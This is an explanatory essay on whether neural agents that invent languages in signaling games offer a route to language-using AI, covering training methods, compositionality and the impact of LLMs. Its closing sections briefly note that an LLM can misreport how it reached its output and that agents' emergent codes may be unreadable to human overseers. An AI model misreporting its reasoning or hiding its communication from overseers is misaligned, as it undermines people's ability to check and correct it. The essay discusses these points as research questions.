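# Simulated language emergence as a route to AI that uses language, and how human-like the resulting languages are

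## How neural networks are made to invent a language

An emergent language is a code that artificial agents develop by interacting with one another, using symbols that had no meaning at the start. An agent here is a program, usually a neural network, that observes something, sends or receives messages, and acts. Researchers first used such experiments to study the origins of human language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, reports that the field grew quickly between 2016 and 2018 and took on a second aim, which was to give machines a way to communicate with each other and eventually with people. Much of the newer work rests on the hypothesis that genuine AI requires the ability to interact through a human-like language. This hypothesis is stated in *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software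 toolkit for these experiments.

Experiments on language emergence bear on two questions: whether an AI system can come to use language by inventing one, and whether that language would be like ours. The questions are connected because an invented code might let two programs cooperate perfectly and still be useless for talking to a person. Most of the experiments are small, and most are variants of one game.

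### Lewis's signaling game

The game comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Convention* (1969), he treated the common use of a language as the solution to a coordination problem, a situation in which people gain by matching their choices and could match them in more than one way. For example, Welsh speakers use Welsh because their neighbours do. People don't have to negotiate such a convention in words, and they couldn't have negotiated the first language that way because they would have needed a language to do it.

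Lepore and Stone describe Lewis's best-known example in *David Lewis on Convention*. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere, who must arrange the defense, can see only the church belfry. If the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere reads the lanterns that way, the defense succeeds. It would succeed equally well if both men swapped the meanings, and would fail only if they followed different codes.

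*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) sets out the general version, which has N states of the world, N signals and N acts, with exactly one right act for each state. The sender sees the state and picks a signal, then the receiver sees the signal and picks an act. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act is right and 0 otherwise. They always earn the full payoff if the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds to each signal with the right act. There are N! such codes, which means two for the lanterns, six for three states and more than 3.6 million for ten. Each is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who departs from it alone does worse. For example, if the sender alone changes the signal for one state, the receiver performs the wrong act in that state. Nothing in the game favours one of these codes over another,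 so a signal's meaning depends entirely on which code the players happen to settle on.

The sender and receiver may also settle into a bad code. If the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always performs the act that suits the most probable state, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Skyrms reports that when strategies spread in proportion to their success, populations facing two equally probable states almost always reach a perfect code, but with three states, or with unequal probabilities, some get stuck with codes that don't distinguish all the states.

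A very simple learning rule is enough to start a code. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes it with urns. The sender has one urn per state, which starts with one ball for each signal, and draws a ball to decide what to send. The receiver has one urn per signal, with balls for acts. After a success, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn. Early successes happen by chance, but each one makes the players more likely to repeat the choices that led to it.

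### Simulations before deep learning

Researchers were running such games on computers well before the current wave. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a 1998 simulation by John Batali in which a sender received the meaning of a simple phrase, such as "you smile", as a string of binary digits. The sender turned this into a sequence of characters, and a receiver had to recover the meaning from them. The messages came to mirror the grammatical structure of the phrases. Luc Steels had robots with cameras play naming games about the objects in front of them. Simon Kirby studied iterated learning, in which a language passes through generations of learners who each receive only a sample of the previous generation's output. This early work addressed narrow questions, mostly with simple agents that researchers had largely built by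 hand. Batali's agents were already neural networks, though, so later work differs mainly in generality and scale. It uses standard network components with little tailoring to the task, takes photographs as input and gives the agents thousands of possible things to talk about. The models are still tiny by the standards of AI in general. According to *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), most of the interesting recent results come from networks with fewer than six million adjustable parameters, which run on a desktop computer.

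### One round of a referential game

In a referential game, the sender describes an item and the receiver must pick it out from several candidates. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes an early deep-learning version that has all the basic components of the game.

The program picks two photographs of different things, say a cat and a car, from a collection covering 463 everyday concepts, and marks one as the target. A vision network already trained to recognize objects converts each photograph into a list of up to 4,096 numbers. The sender receives both lists, always with the target first. The receiver gets the same two lists in random order, with no indication of which is the target.

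The sender then multiplies the lists by its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and compresses each picture into 50 values. It uses these values to compute a score for every symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws one symbol at random according to those probabilities. The symbol is only an index, such as "number 7".

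The receiver converts the symbol and each of the two pictures into a list of 50 numbers, then measures how well the symbol's list fits each picture's. It guesses at random, with a higher probability for the picture that fits better. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. After every batch of 32 games, the training program adjusts the weights of both networks to make choices that led to reward more likely. The networks share no weights and start with no agreed meanings for the symbols.

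After 50,000 training iterations, the agents succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of test games under every design. Some senders achieved this with only two of the 100 available symbols, because a symbol in this game only has to distinguish one picture from another, and a single contrast that both agents can detect is usually enough.

Later games mostly use longer messages. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) gave the sender a recurrent network, which produces one symbol at a time, based partly on the previous symbol, until it emits a stop symbol or reaches a maximum length. The sender saw only the target, and the receiver had to find it among 127 distractors. With a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and up to 14 positions, there are about 10⁵⁶ possible messages.

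In the reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the sender's input from the message alone, whether that input is a picture or a list of attributes such as shape, color and style. Color alone is enough to distinguish a red dress from a blue suit, but a message used to rebuild the red dress must also specify the garment. Kharitonov and colleagues used the game with images of handwritten digits and messages of two symbols from a vocabulary of ten, then fed the trained receiver all 100 possible messages. The first symbol tended to determine which digit the receiver drew. The second sometimes had no effect and sometimes changed the style; for one choice of first symbol, it set the slant of a "1". Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 21 used only referential games and nine used only reconstruction games.

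### Training through discrete symbols

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation works backwards from the output through each operation, and it requires every operation to respond smoothly to small changes.

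The sender's choice of symbol does not change smoothly with its weights. A small change to one weight nearly always leaves the symbol, and therefore the receiver's error, unchanged, while a larger change makes the output jump to a different symbol. The slope of the error with respect to that weight is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the sender.

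One way to avoid the missing gradient is to let the agents exchange lists of continuous numbers. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the sender and receiver then amount to a single large network in which each has access to the other's internal states, and that the messages lose the discreteness that all human languages have. Researchers who want something comparable to language therefore usually keep the symbols and work around the gradient problem in one of two ways.

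REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, does with weights roughly what the extra balls do in the urns. After each game it changes the sender's weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(m | x)

Here x is the input, m the message the sender drew, and πθ(m | x) the probability the sender gave to that message. The gradient term ∇θ log πθ(m | x) is the direction in weight space that makes the message more probable. R is the reward, b a baseline, commonly the average of recent rewards, and η a small step size. The update makes the message more probable if the reward exceeds the baseline and less probable if it falls below. Suppose the sender gives symbols A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and draws B, with a baseline of 0.5. If the rule acts directly on the two symbols' scores with a step size of 1, a success raises the probability of B to about 0.55 and a failure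 lowers it to about 0.27.

REINFORCE trains the sender using only a score at the end of each round, so it needs no differentiable path between the agents. Its estimates are noisy, because the probability of a long message is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and a single reward applies to all of them, including those that made no difference. In *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) recommend large batches and a baseline to steady the estimates, plus a bonus for varied choices so that the sender does not settle on a mediocre code too soon. The receiver is easier to train because the right answer is known after each round, so it can learn by ordinary gradient descent.

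The Gumbel-softmax approximation, which two research groups introduced in 2016, replaces the abrupt choice with a gradual one during training. It adds a random number gᵢ to the logarithm of each symbol's probability pᵢ. With the right kind of random number, picking the largest sum is the same as drawing a symbol with the original probabilities. The method then blurs "pick the largest" into a set of proportions:

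yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The random numbers are gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), with each uᵢ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature τ brings the mixture closer to a single symbol. For the same two symbols, with gᵢ equal to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the result is 40 percent A and 60 percent B at τ = 1, and about 2 percent A and 98 percent B at τ = 0.1. Because the formula is smooth, training can propagate the receiver's error back through it to the sender.

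But a mixture of symbols can carry more information than a single symbol, and Havrylov and Titov found that success fell by up to 20 percent when agents trained on mixtures were tested with real symbols. They therefore used the "straight-through" version, which sends a real symbol forward and uses the smooth formula only for the backward calculation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but much less noisy. In their game, REINFORCE usually took five times as many updates to converge, although it did better when messages were one symbol long. Rita and colleagues object that passing the exact error from receiver to sender is unrealistic, because it works as if the two were mentally connected, and people don't learn to talk to each other that way. In Bailey and colleagues' table, 16 studies used the straight-through method, 11 used REINFORCE and four used a hybrid.

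### What would make an invented language like a human one

Success in a game does not show what kind of code the agents have found. Researchers have looked most often for compositionality, which means that the meaning of a message is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. In a compositional code, a message with parts m₁ and m₂ has the meaning I(m₁m₂) = f(I(m₁), I(m₂)), where I maps messages to their meanings and f is a fixed rule for combining meanings. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words but differ in meaning because the words are combined differently.

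Suppose a sender uses the message 3 7 for a red dress and 5 2 for a blue suit. If the first symbol stands for the color and the second for the garment, the code is compositional, and a receiver that has learned the parts can interpret 3 2 as "red suit" without having seen that message before. In a holistic code, only the whole message has a meaning, so 3 2 could mean a blue dress, or nothing, even if 3 7 and 5 2 had the same meanings as before. Those two messages alone are therefore not enough to tell which kind of code the sender is using.

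Generalization is success on inputs that were absent from training. To test it, researchers usually hold back some combinations, such as every red suit, while the agents still see other red things and other suits. Agents that have merely memorized a separate message for each item do well in training and badly on the test. Because this test measures performance, researchers use other statistics to measure compositionality, a property of the code, more directly. One is topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among the messages for them.

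The sender and receiver can treat the same code differently. Freeborn shows that in standard signaling models, a receiver can respond correctly to messages that the sender composes from meaningful parts, yet learn each combination as an unanalyzed whole. If such a receiver loses the meaning of one part, it also loses the information in the other. By contrast, a person who catches only the word "red" in a description of clothes still knows something about them. To fix this, Freeborn reinforces the receiver's response to each part separately.

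A code might resemble human language in ways other than compositionality. Human words mostly stand for concepts such as "dog", whereas an agent's symbol might track only the brightness of a patch of the image. The most frequent words in human languages tend to be short (Zipf's law of abbreviation). Speech divides into words, and words are built from sounds that mean nothing alone. Human languages also have grammar, including classes of words with different functions, phrases nested inside phrases, and links between distant words. Members of a community largely share one set of conventions and use it both to speak and to understand, whereas many simulated agents only do one or the other.

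## The argument that AI needs a human-like language and must learn it by use

The hypothesis that genuine AI requires a human-like language gives no reason by itself for letting agents invent one. An engineer could accept it and set about teaching a machine English. The full argument for emergent language has three premises:

1. An AI system of general ability must interact through a human-like language.
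2. Passive exposure to text cannot teach a system to interact, so it must learn language by using it.
3. Agents that need to communicate in order to succeed will develop a human-like language.

Researchers are more confident in some of these claims than in others. Lazaridou and Baroni treat it as true by definition that passive exposure fails, but call it "wishful thinking" to hope that an invented code will have good properties beyond solving its task.

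### What an AI system might need language for

A machine might need language to talk to people, to work with other machines, or to think. How human-like the language has to be depends on the purpose.

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) treat language as an interface between machines and people. They argue that it would be senseless to build a machine for complex operations if we could not specify its aims or understand its output, and that natural language is the easiest and most powerful way to do both. A machine that masters natural language also gains access to most of what people have written down. They take no position on whether the machine should reason internally in a "language of thought", Jerry Fodor's term for a language-like code in which thinking takes place. An interface has to use a language that people already speak, or one that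 a program can translate into theirs.

In a talk five years later, *Is compositionality overrated?*, Baroni (2020) gave a different reason, that machines need to coordinate with each other. Each neural network of the time did one thing very well, like an old Unix command-line tool, and engineers had to combine networks by hand. A single network that could do everything still seemed very far away, so Baroni thought it more realistic, though still ambitious, to give specialized networks a language for solving problems together, as human experts in different fields do. The language need not be English, but it would have to be flexible enough for tasks nobody had planned for. Baroni added that nobody has a ready-made language for these situations from which to generate training examples, which is the most obvious reason to let the networks develop their own.

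Bailey and colleagues are interested in language as a route to symbol-like thought. They start from the binding problem, which is how a brain works out which signals come from the same source. A listener at a noisy party, for example, can pick one conversation out of a jumble of sound. People divide a scene into things, such as a bird and a door, and relations, such as "is chasing", within tens of milliseconds. This also lets them apply a familiar pattern to a new case, as when a student understands a battery by thinking of a water reservoir. Artificial networks are worse at this, and Bailey and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the networks need so much more data. They cite an estimate that people learn language from 10,000 to 100,000 times less data than large language models (LLMs), which are networks trained on very large amounts of human text to predict what comes next.

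Invented languages are relevant here because a sender that receives a picture but can transmit only a few discrete symbols has to turn continuous input into something like a list of named features. If researchers find out when those symbols come to stand for reusable concepts, such as "red" or "square", they may learn how to make networks represent the world this way more generally. Bailey and colleagues claim only that the work "may contribute" to such systems. For this purpose, the language needs parts with stable meanings that combine systematically, but it could differ from English in every other respect.

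### The roadmap's Teacher, Learner and Environment

The 2015 roadmap shows what learning a language by use might involve, although none of its programs invents a language. The Learner is the system being trained. The Teacher sets it tasks and rewards it. The Environment is a world made of text, like an old adventure game, with cells to walk through, walls, water, and objects such as pears and mugs. Researchers fully script the Teacher and the Environment. The Learner receives everything, including rewards of 1 or −1, through one input channel, and it acts only by writing messages to the Teacher or the Environment.

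In the first lessons, the Teacher gives the Learner a command to copy, "I move", and tells it to send this to the Environment. At first the Learner produces random characters and gets no reward. When its output happens to contain the right command with the right address, the Environment reports a move and the Learner gets a reward. Over time, the Learner drops the unnecessary characters. In later tasks the reward depends only on the command's effect, so a correct command gets no reward if a wall blocks the move.

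The Teacher then starts to give instructions too loose for the Environment to interpret. If the task is to "pick an object", the Learner has to name a particular one, because the Environment's language has no word for objects in general. It might try "apple" and fail, then try "pear" and succeed, and eventually learn that looking first saves time. After the Learner carries out "move and move", the Teacher tells it that this is called "move two times". With a few such examples, the Learner should be able to turn left three times with little further training. It also learns to ask the Teacher for directions when a random search would take too long. Mikolov and colleagues wanted to score Learners by how many unfamiliar tasks they mastered in a fixed time, perhaps with a Teacher who spoke a new language, so that memorized phrases would help little.

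The Learner would pick up only a very poor version of natural language this way, but the plan was for it to acquire a general ability to learn and then extend its language quickly through contact with real people and the internet. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), called the roadmap the only proposed end-to-end description of how to train such a system, but pointed out that it had no concrete proposals for the hardest parts, such as a long-term memory for skills and a way of combining them. Mikolov and colleagues conceded that a simulation might lead researchers to overestimate the importance of phenomena that matter little outside it.

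### Why text might not be enough

The case for learning by use draws on a functional view of language, which explains language by what people do with it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings one. In their language, knowing what the word means is knowing what to do with it. J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that a person who says "I promise" is making a promise rather than describing something. Herbert Clark, in *Using Language* (1996), treated conversation as a joint activity, like playing a duet, in which speaker and listener continually check that they have understood each other.

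*A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (Gauthier and Mordatch, 2016) turned this view into a test, under which an agent counts as understanding language only if it can use it productively to achieve goals outside language, such as reaching a place or moving an object. The paper criticized the usual practice of scoring a program on a fixed collection of text because it treats language as an end in itself. In the simplest version of the proposed alternative, a "parent" agent already speaks a language, perhaps simplified English, and helps a "child" agent only when the child asks in that language. The child therefore has to learn the language to complete its tasks.

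They also thought the roadmap's text-only world gave the agent too little information. In their example, an agent carrying a box of eggs asks whether there is a table nearby, learns there is one to its left, and puts the box on it. The table is missing a leg, so the box slides off and the eggs break. The agent could have asked about the legs, but it can't ask about every possible problem, such as whether the table is on fire. An image would have shown the missing leg without anyone mentioning it.

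Lazaridou and Baroni make the most sweeping claim, that an agent cannot learn to act or interact "just by being passively exposed to lots of data", even if the data are records of interactions. This is true by definition only in the narrow sense that a network that has done nothing but fit data has had no practice in acting and seeing what follows. It may still have learned enough to act well. For example, a program trained only to predict the next move in records of expert chess games can play chess by making the moves it predicts, and only a trial will show how well it plays. The same is true of conversation, and LLMs have since been tried at it. The functional view doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns what meaning is and leaves open how a learner must acquire it. Text is itself a record of people using words, although it often omits the situation they were in and always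 omits the consequences of anything the learner might have said.

Bailey and colleagues make a better argument, based on what training rewards. A model trained to predict text does well if its continuation is unsurprising, whether or not it is true. The sender in a cooperative game does well only if its message helps the receiver, so training favours messages that are informative, relevant, unambiguous and truthful. These are roughly the qualities that the philosopher Paul Grice said cooperative speakers should aim for. The argument depends on the agents sharing a reward. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2018 negotiation game by Cao and colleagues in which agents trained for their own gain made no meaningful use of the message channel and coordinated only through their offers. Even with a shared reward, the argument supports training on use in any language, including English.

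### From teaching a language to inventing one

Baroni was also among the researchers who proposed removing the Teacher. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016), in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, objected that a human teacher has to take part in every step of training, which is impractical at scale, while a scripted one only moves the hand-engineering from the learner to the teacher. The roadmap's Teacher rewards only responses that exactly match a short list its programmers wrote in advance. The 2016 paper proposed putting several learners together to serve as each other's environment. People would still choose the tasks, but the agents would work out how to communicate. For instance, an agent that wanted an object another agent had would ask for it in various ways until one worked.

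The proposal kept a role for text, since large-scale statistical learning was expected to remain important for producing grammatical sentences and recognizing kinds of objects. Interaction was meant to teach skills that make sense only between partners, such as referring to one particular thing or asking a good question. This moderate position is easier to defend than the later claim that passive exposure, by definition, cannot work.

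Removing the Teacher reduces the resources needed for training, and the language can in principle grow with the tasks, beyond what the Teacher's script contains. But the Teacher was the only part of the system that used anything like a human language. The roadmap's Learner makes progress by getting closer to the Teacher's simplified English. Two untrained agents have no such target, so they can succeed with any code they both follow, as in Lewis's game.

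Going from "agents must learn language by use" to "agents should invent their own" therefore requires a separate premise. Gauthier and Mordatch accept the first claim but don't go on to the second. They call simulations in which all the agents build a new language together interesting, but set them aside as a different task from acquiring and understanding an existing language.

Noukhovitch (2019) states the missing premise most boldly, in *What is Emergent Communication and Why You Should Care*. If words get their meaning from use, as Wittgenstein held, then agents in an environment resembling the real world might develop something equivalent to a natural language. A program could then learn to map it onto the language that people use in the same environment, and the resulting system might understand words better than one that has only read them. Noukhovitch calls this "something of a moonshot".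 The 2016 proposal was more guarded. It hypothesized that agents would have to develop language production and understanding to cooperate, and only "with the right priors and constraints".

Pilot experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues showed why that qualification matters. In a one-symbol referential game, the sender had a vocabulary of only two symbols. The agents still came close to solving the game, although no two English words could distinguish every pair of objects. The symbols reflected low-level numerical comparisons between the two images and had no use outside the game. The researchers concluded that grounding the agents' communication in natural language would be crucial, which brings back some of the teaching they had set out to avoid.

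Later assessments are no more optimistic. In *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) describe "rederiving human language" as the goal that gives most other uses of the research their value. They found many papers on single features of human language but none that had pursued the whole goal. They allow that the goal may be impossible in practice or even in principle, but think partial success could still be useful.

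### Whether people or machines need an invented language

An interface with people can use a language that already exists, so it does not require an invented one. Lazaridou and Baroni report a 2018 experiment by Crandall and colleagues in which people and machines played repeated games that rewarded cooperation. They rarely cooperated without messages, but cooperated more when they could exchange them in natural language, as pairs of people also did. This is good evidence that language helps machines work with us, but researchers had scripted the machines' messages.

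An invented language could still be a useful step if a program could translate it or if inventing it taught agents a general skill. Translation is easy when each invented symbol matches a human word, because the program only has to relabel the symbols. It is much harder when a symbol stands for a difference in brightness between two images, which English has no word for. Noukhovitch's proposal relies on similar environments to prevent such mismatches, but the mismatch arose in the pilot experiments even though the pictures showed ordinary objects.

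Lazaridou and Baroni point out that experimenters usually test agents with the partners they trained with, so a high score may reflect only how well the agents have adapted to each other rather than a general skill. They cite Carroll and colleagues (2019), who found that machines that had learned to cooperate with other machines on a task without language did not easily transfer that ability to human partners.

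Specialized networks may have no suitable language to learn, so coordination among machines is a stronger reason to invent one. It is a weaker reason to make that language human-like, because computers already communicate through protocols such as Bluetooth that resemble no human language. Noukhovitch expects learned protocols to do better than fixed ones because they need not follow rules that people can devise. In a 2016 study by Foerster and colleagues, which Lazaridou and Baroni describe, agents that exchanged continuous numbers coordinated consistently better than agents that did not communicate. Discrete symbols, which are more like language, gave no consistent advantage as the environment became more complex.

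Boldt and Mortensen reply that human language is the best model we have of a code that copes with noise and new situations. They also acknowledge that no multi-agent task has yet been definitively shown to benefit from emergent communication. In his talk, Baroni gives a more practical reason to want a human-like code. People may need to understand what the machines are telling each other, if only to check that they are not planning something harmful. For that purpose, the language is again partly an interface with people.

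### Thought without language

People who lose their language can keep the ability to think, which suggests that thinking does not require language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many such cases. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, have great difficulty with both words and grammar but can still solve mathematical problems, plan, reason about causes, and work out what another person believes.

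Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. A network of areas in the left hemisphere responds to language whether people hear it, read it or see it signed, and responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The same areas respond little when people do mathematics, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about someone else's beliefs. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can also have an intellectual disability but close to typical language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought that researchers have tested.

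This evidence counts against the idea that a machine must have a language in order to think. It does not affect the case for language as an interface, and Mikolov and colleagues made no claim about inner reasoning that it could refute. Bailey and colleagues need only the weaker idea that inventing a language might help a network form symbol-like concepts, and the evidence on this is less clear.

One reply is that language may help a mind develop even if the mature mind can do without it. Children and apes who learn a word or symbol for "same" can do some tasks that involve comparing relations, and so can children who hear the larger of two objects called "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". Fedorenko and colleagues answer that language and reasoning already occupy separate brain areas in young children. They also point to deaf children whose parents do not sign and who spend years with little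 or no access to language. Some of these children's reasoning develops late, but they can still learn mathematics and reason about relations and causes.

Fedorenko and colleagues expect this deprivation to do some harm because language is an important source of information about the world. If language helps a child mainly by supplying information, there is little reason to expect the same benefit from emergent language, since two untrained agents have no accumulated knowledge to pass on to each other. The experiments with labels are more encouraging, because in them the word helps by drawing attention to a feature the child can already see.

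Symbols can also exist without language. The digit "9" is a symbol, and the brain's language areas don't respond to mathematical reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether human thought relies on symbols, on the more diffuse representations typical of neural networks, or on both. Bailey and colleagues could therefore be right that networks need something like symbols, but communication might be only one way to produce them. An engineer might use communication simply because a narrow, discrete channel is a convenient constraint on training. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Xu and colleagues as evidence that agents in communication games learn to separate the underlying features of their input. This version of the argument doesn't depend on neuroscience, and other training methods that produce the same result would work just as well.

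Some linguists reject the conclusion about human thought. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts and is used primarily to communicate with oneself, and that, like art, it is not "for" anything. The claim about the brain has also met resistance, and Fedorenko and colleagues have published a reply to an article called *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*. But Watumull's view would also weaken the case for research on emergent language. If human language did not get its form from communication, there is little reason to expect that rewarding agents for communicating will produce a language like it.

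Fedorenko and colleagues give that expectation more support than Watumull does. They argue that communication has shaped human languages at every level, and that hierarchy and composition in grammar probably result from competing pressures to be simple enough to learn and expressive enough to be useful. If so, agents under the same pressures might arrive at similar structures. But the pressures on human language acted on learners who already had human memories and concepts. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that language may be compositional simply because thought already was, in which case agents without compositional thought would lack the source of that structure.

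### The separate aim of explaining human language

Research on emergent language also has a scientific purpose that does not depend on this argument. *Recommendations for Systematic Research on Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) separates engineering goals, such as talking with people or generating synthetic training data, from the goal of understanding how language forms and changes. Researchers cannot rerun the origin of human language, so they rely on historical records, observations of living speakers and small laboratory studies. In a simulation, they can change one condition at a time and watch a language form from the beginning. Noukhovitch calls the result a "how-possibly" model, which shows how a feature of language could have arisen.

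For this purpose, a failure can be as informative as a success. If agents that need to communicate do not develop a compositional code, then that need is not sufficient to produce one, at least in learners of that kind, and researchers can add other conditions until they find what is missing. Bailey and colleagues point out that LLMs are poorly suited to the question because they have already learned from enormous amounts of compositional language. Researchers can use agents that start with no language to learn what makes compositionality appear, but only in neural networks. What such a simulation implies about our ancestors therefore depends on how closely the agents and their situation resemble the people they represent.

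## What built AI systems show about the argument

In 2020, networks that could solve problems by communicating with each other and with people were still a goal. Lazaridou and Baroni expected this ability to make networks more flexible and more useful in everyday life. By late 2026, people give LLMs instructions in ordinary language, and the models converse, write programs and carry out long tasks. Programs built on them also exchange messages with each other on a large scale. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), by a team including Henry Price and Andrea Baronchelli, covers more than 2.5 million messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in simulated towns, in grid worlds and on a public social network. The agents coined many new names, few of which became shared, but they did not have to invent a language first because they already had human language.

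### How language models came to use language

An LLM first learns to predict human text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log pθ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token that actually comes next and pθ is the probability the model gave it. If that probability is 0.25, the token adds about 1.39 to the loss, and if it is 0.5, about 0.69. Nobody tells the model what a word means or rewards it for getting anything done with words. But spelling, grammar, facts about the world and the usual course of a conversation all affect what comes next, so a model that predicts well has to pick up a good deal of each.

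This produces a program that continues text. Given a question, it might answer, or it might add more questions, because lists of questions are also common in text. Developers therefore train it further. In one method, people compare answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. The REINFORCE rule trains a sender on the same principle.

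Another method rewards success at a task. Bailey and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model whose developers improved its reasoning with large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its working and an answer, and if the answer is correct, training makes both the working and the answer more likely in future.

### What their success refutes

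These models show that an AI system can learn to use language without inventing one. It may still be true that agents that need to communicate will develop a human-like language, but an engineer who wants to build a machine that talks no longer has to rely on this. The models don't refute the claim that a generally capable AI must interact through a human-like language. The most capable systems do interact that way, but this is weak support because developers built them to.

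The claim that passive exposure to text cannot teach interaction holds up less well. A model trained only on prediction can keep up a conversation if someone formats the text as a dialogue for it to continue. Lazaridou and Baroni had ruled this out more or less by definition. Still, developers usually go on to train the model on the results of its own words, whether the result is a person's approval or a correct answer. Supporters of the functional view of language can fairly point out that these systems became much more useful once their training included using language.

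It is hard to say how much each stage contributes, but the later ones could hardly work alone. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model sometimes produces. A model choosing at random from 50,000 tokens would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer. A model that has learned from text produces sensible answers often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the better ones.

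The result is fairly close to what Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni proposed in 2016. They expected statistical learning to teach networks to produce grammatical sentences and interaction to teach them conversational skills. Unlike in their proposal, the interaction takes place in a language people already speak. LLMs have also weakened Baroni's argument that networks need to develop a language because nobody has a ready-made one for coordinating them. English is flexible enough for much of this coordination, though it may not be the best code for it.

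The success of LLMs doesn't show whether a need to communicate can produce a language, because LLMs learn from languages that human communities developed over many generations of use.

### The case for emergent language since LLMs

Bailey and colleagues ask why compositional emergent languages are still interesting if LLMs have already mastered compositional human ones. They do not present the two approaches as rivals, and they concede that emergent languages are far less complex than natural ones and that the problems these agents solve are trivial by comparison. They argue that emergent languages are still interesting because the agents are under pressure to send informative and truthful messages, the experiments are inexpensive to run, and the agents have never seen a compositional language.

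The first of these points draws a contrast with next-token prediction, which rewards unsurprising text. This contrast applies less well to the later stages of training. A program that checks mathematical answers rewards correctness. Human feedback rewards whatever people prefer, which can include pleasing falsehoods, but that is a different fault from the one Bailey and colleagues describe.

The pressure to be informative is also not always enough to produce informative messages. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) trained a sender to pass on rules for transforming colored grids, such as rotating or recoloring them. The sender saw a few worked examples and sent eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32. The receiver saw only those symbols and a new grid, which it had to transform correctly. When the sender learned from reward alone and met all the rules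 from the beginning, it drifted towards sending almost the same message every time. The receiver then learns to ignore the message, so the sender gains nothing by varying it, which is the same bad equilibrium as in Lewis's game.

These pairs solved only 2.3 percent of test cases with new three-step transformations. Agents that first practiced single operations solved 15.8 percent. Without that practice, agents solved 15.0 percent when they received an added reward for messages that depended on what the sender saw. Not every set of rules led to the problem, and Capone could not predict which ones would. But a shared goal evidently does not guarantee informative messages, because it rewards them only if the receiver already uses them.

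Even a truthful code may be unreadable to outsiders. All the perfect codes in Lewis's game report the state correctly, but an outsider cannot tell what a signal means without knowing which code the players use. Capone's agents show that finding out might take a lot of work. A new receiver, trained only on the messages of a finished sender, solved 11 to 15 percent of the new transformations, compared with 0.4 percent when Capone shuffled the messages. The messages therefore carried information that another network could learn. Yet the message for a pair of operations contained the message for one of its parts in only 2 to 4 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Someone who knew the messages for "rotate" and "recolor" would be hardly any closer to reading the message for doing both.

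This weakens the step from truthful messages to safe and interpretable AI. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that emergent languages are harder for people to interpret, but still think the approach may have better prospects for safety. They point out that an LLM can misreport how it arrived at its output. That is a weakness, but readable text at least gives a person something to check. The agents' reward depends on whether the receiver understands the message, not on whether a person watching does.

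The argument that emergent-language models need little computation is true but limited. Most of the interesting experiments use models with fewer than six million parameters, while a 2022 language model that Bailey and colleagues mention had 530 billion, almost 90,000 times that number. Small models let researchers repeat an experiment many times. Capone, for example, compared 50 reward-trained runs under 12 conditions. But Bailey and colleagues say that the ease of running experiments has no bearing on whether the field is valid. They also warn that its small models and simple environments may limit how far the conclusions apply. Needing little computation is a good reason to use these models for science, but it doesn't show that they can lead to AI that uses language.

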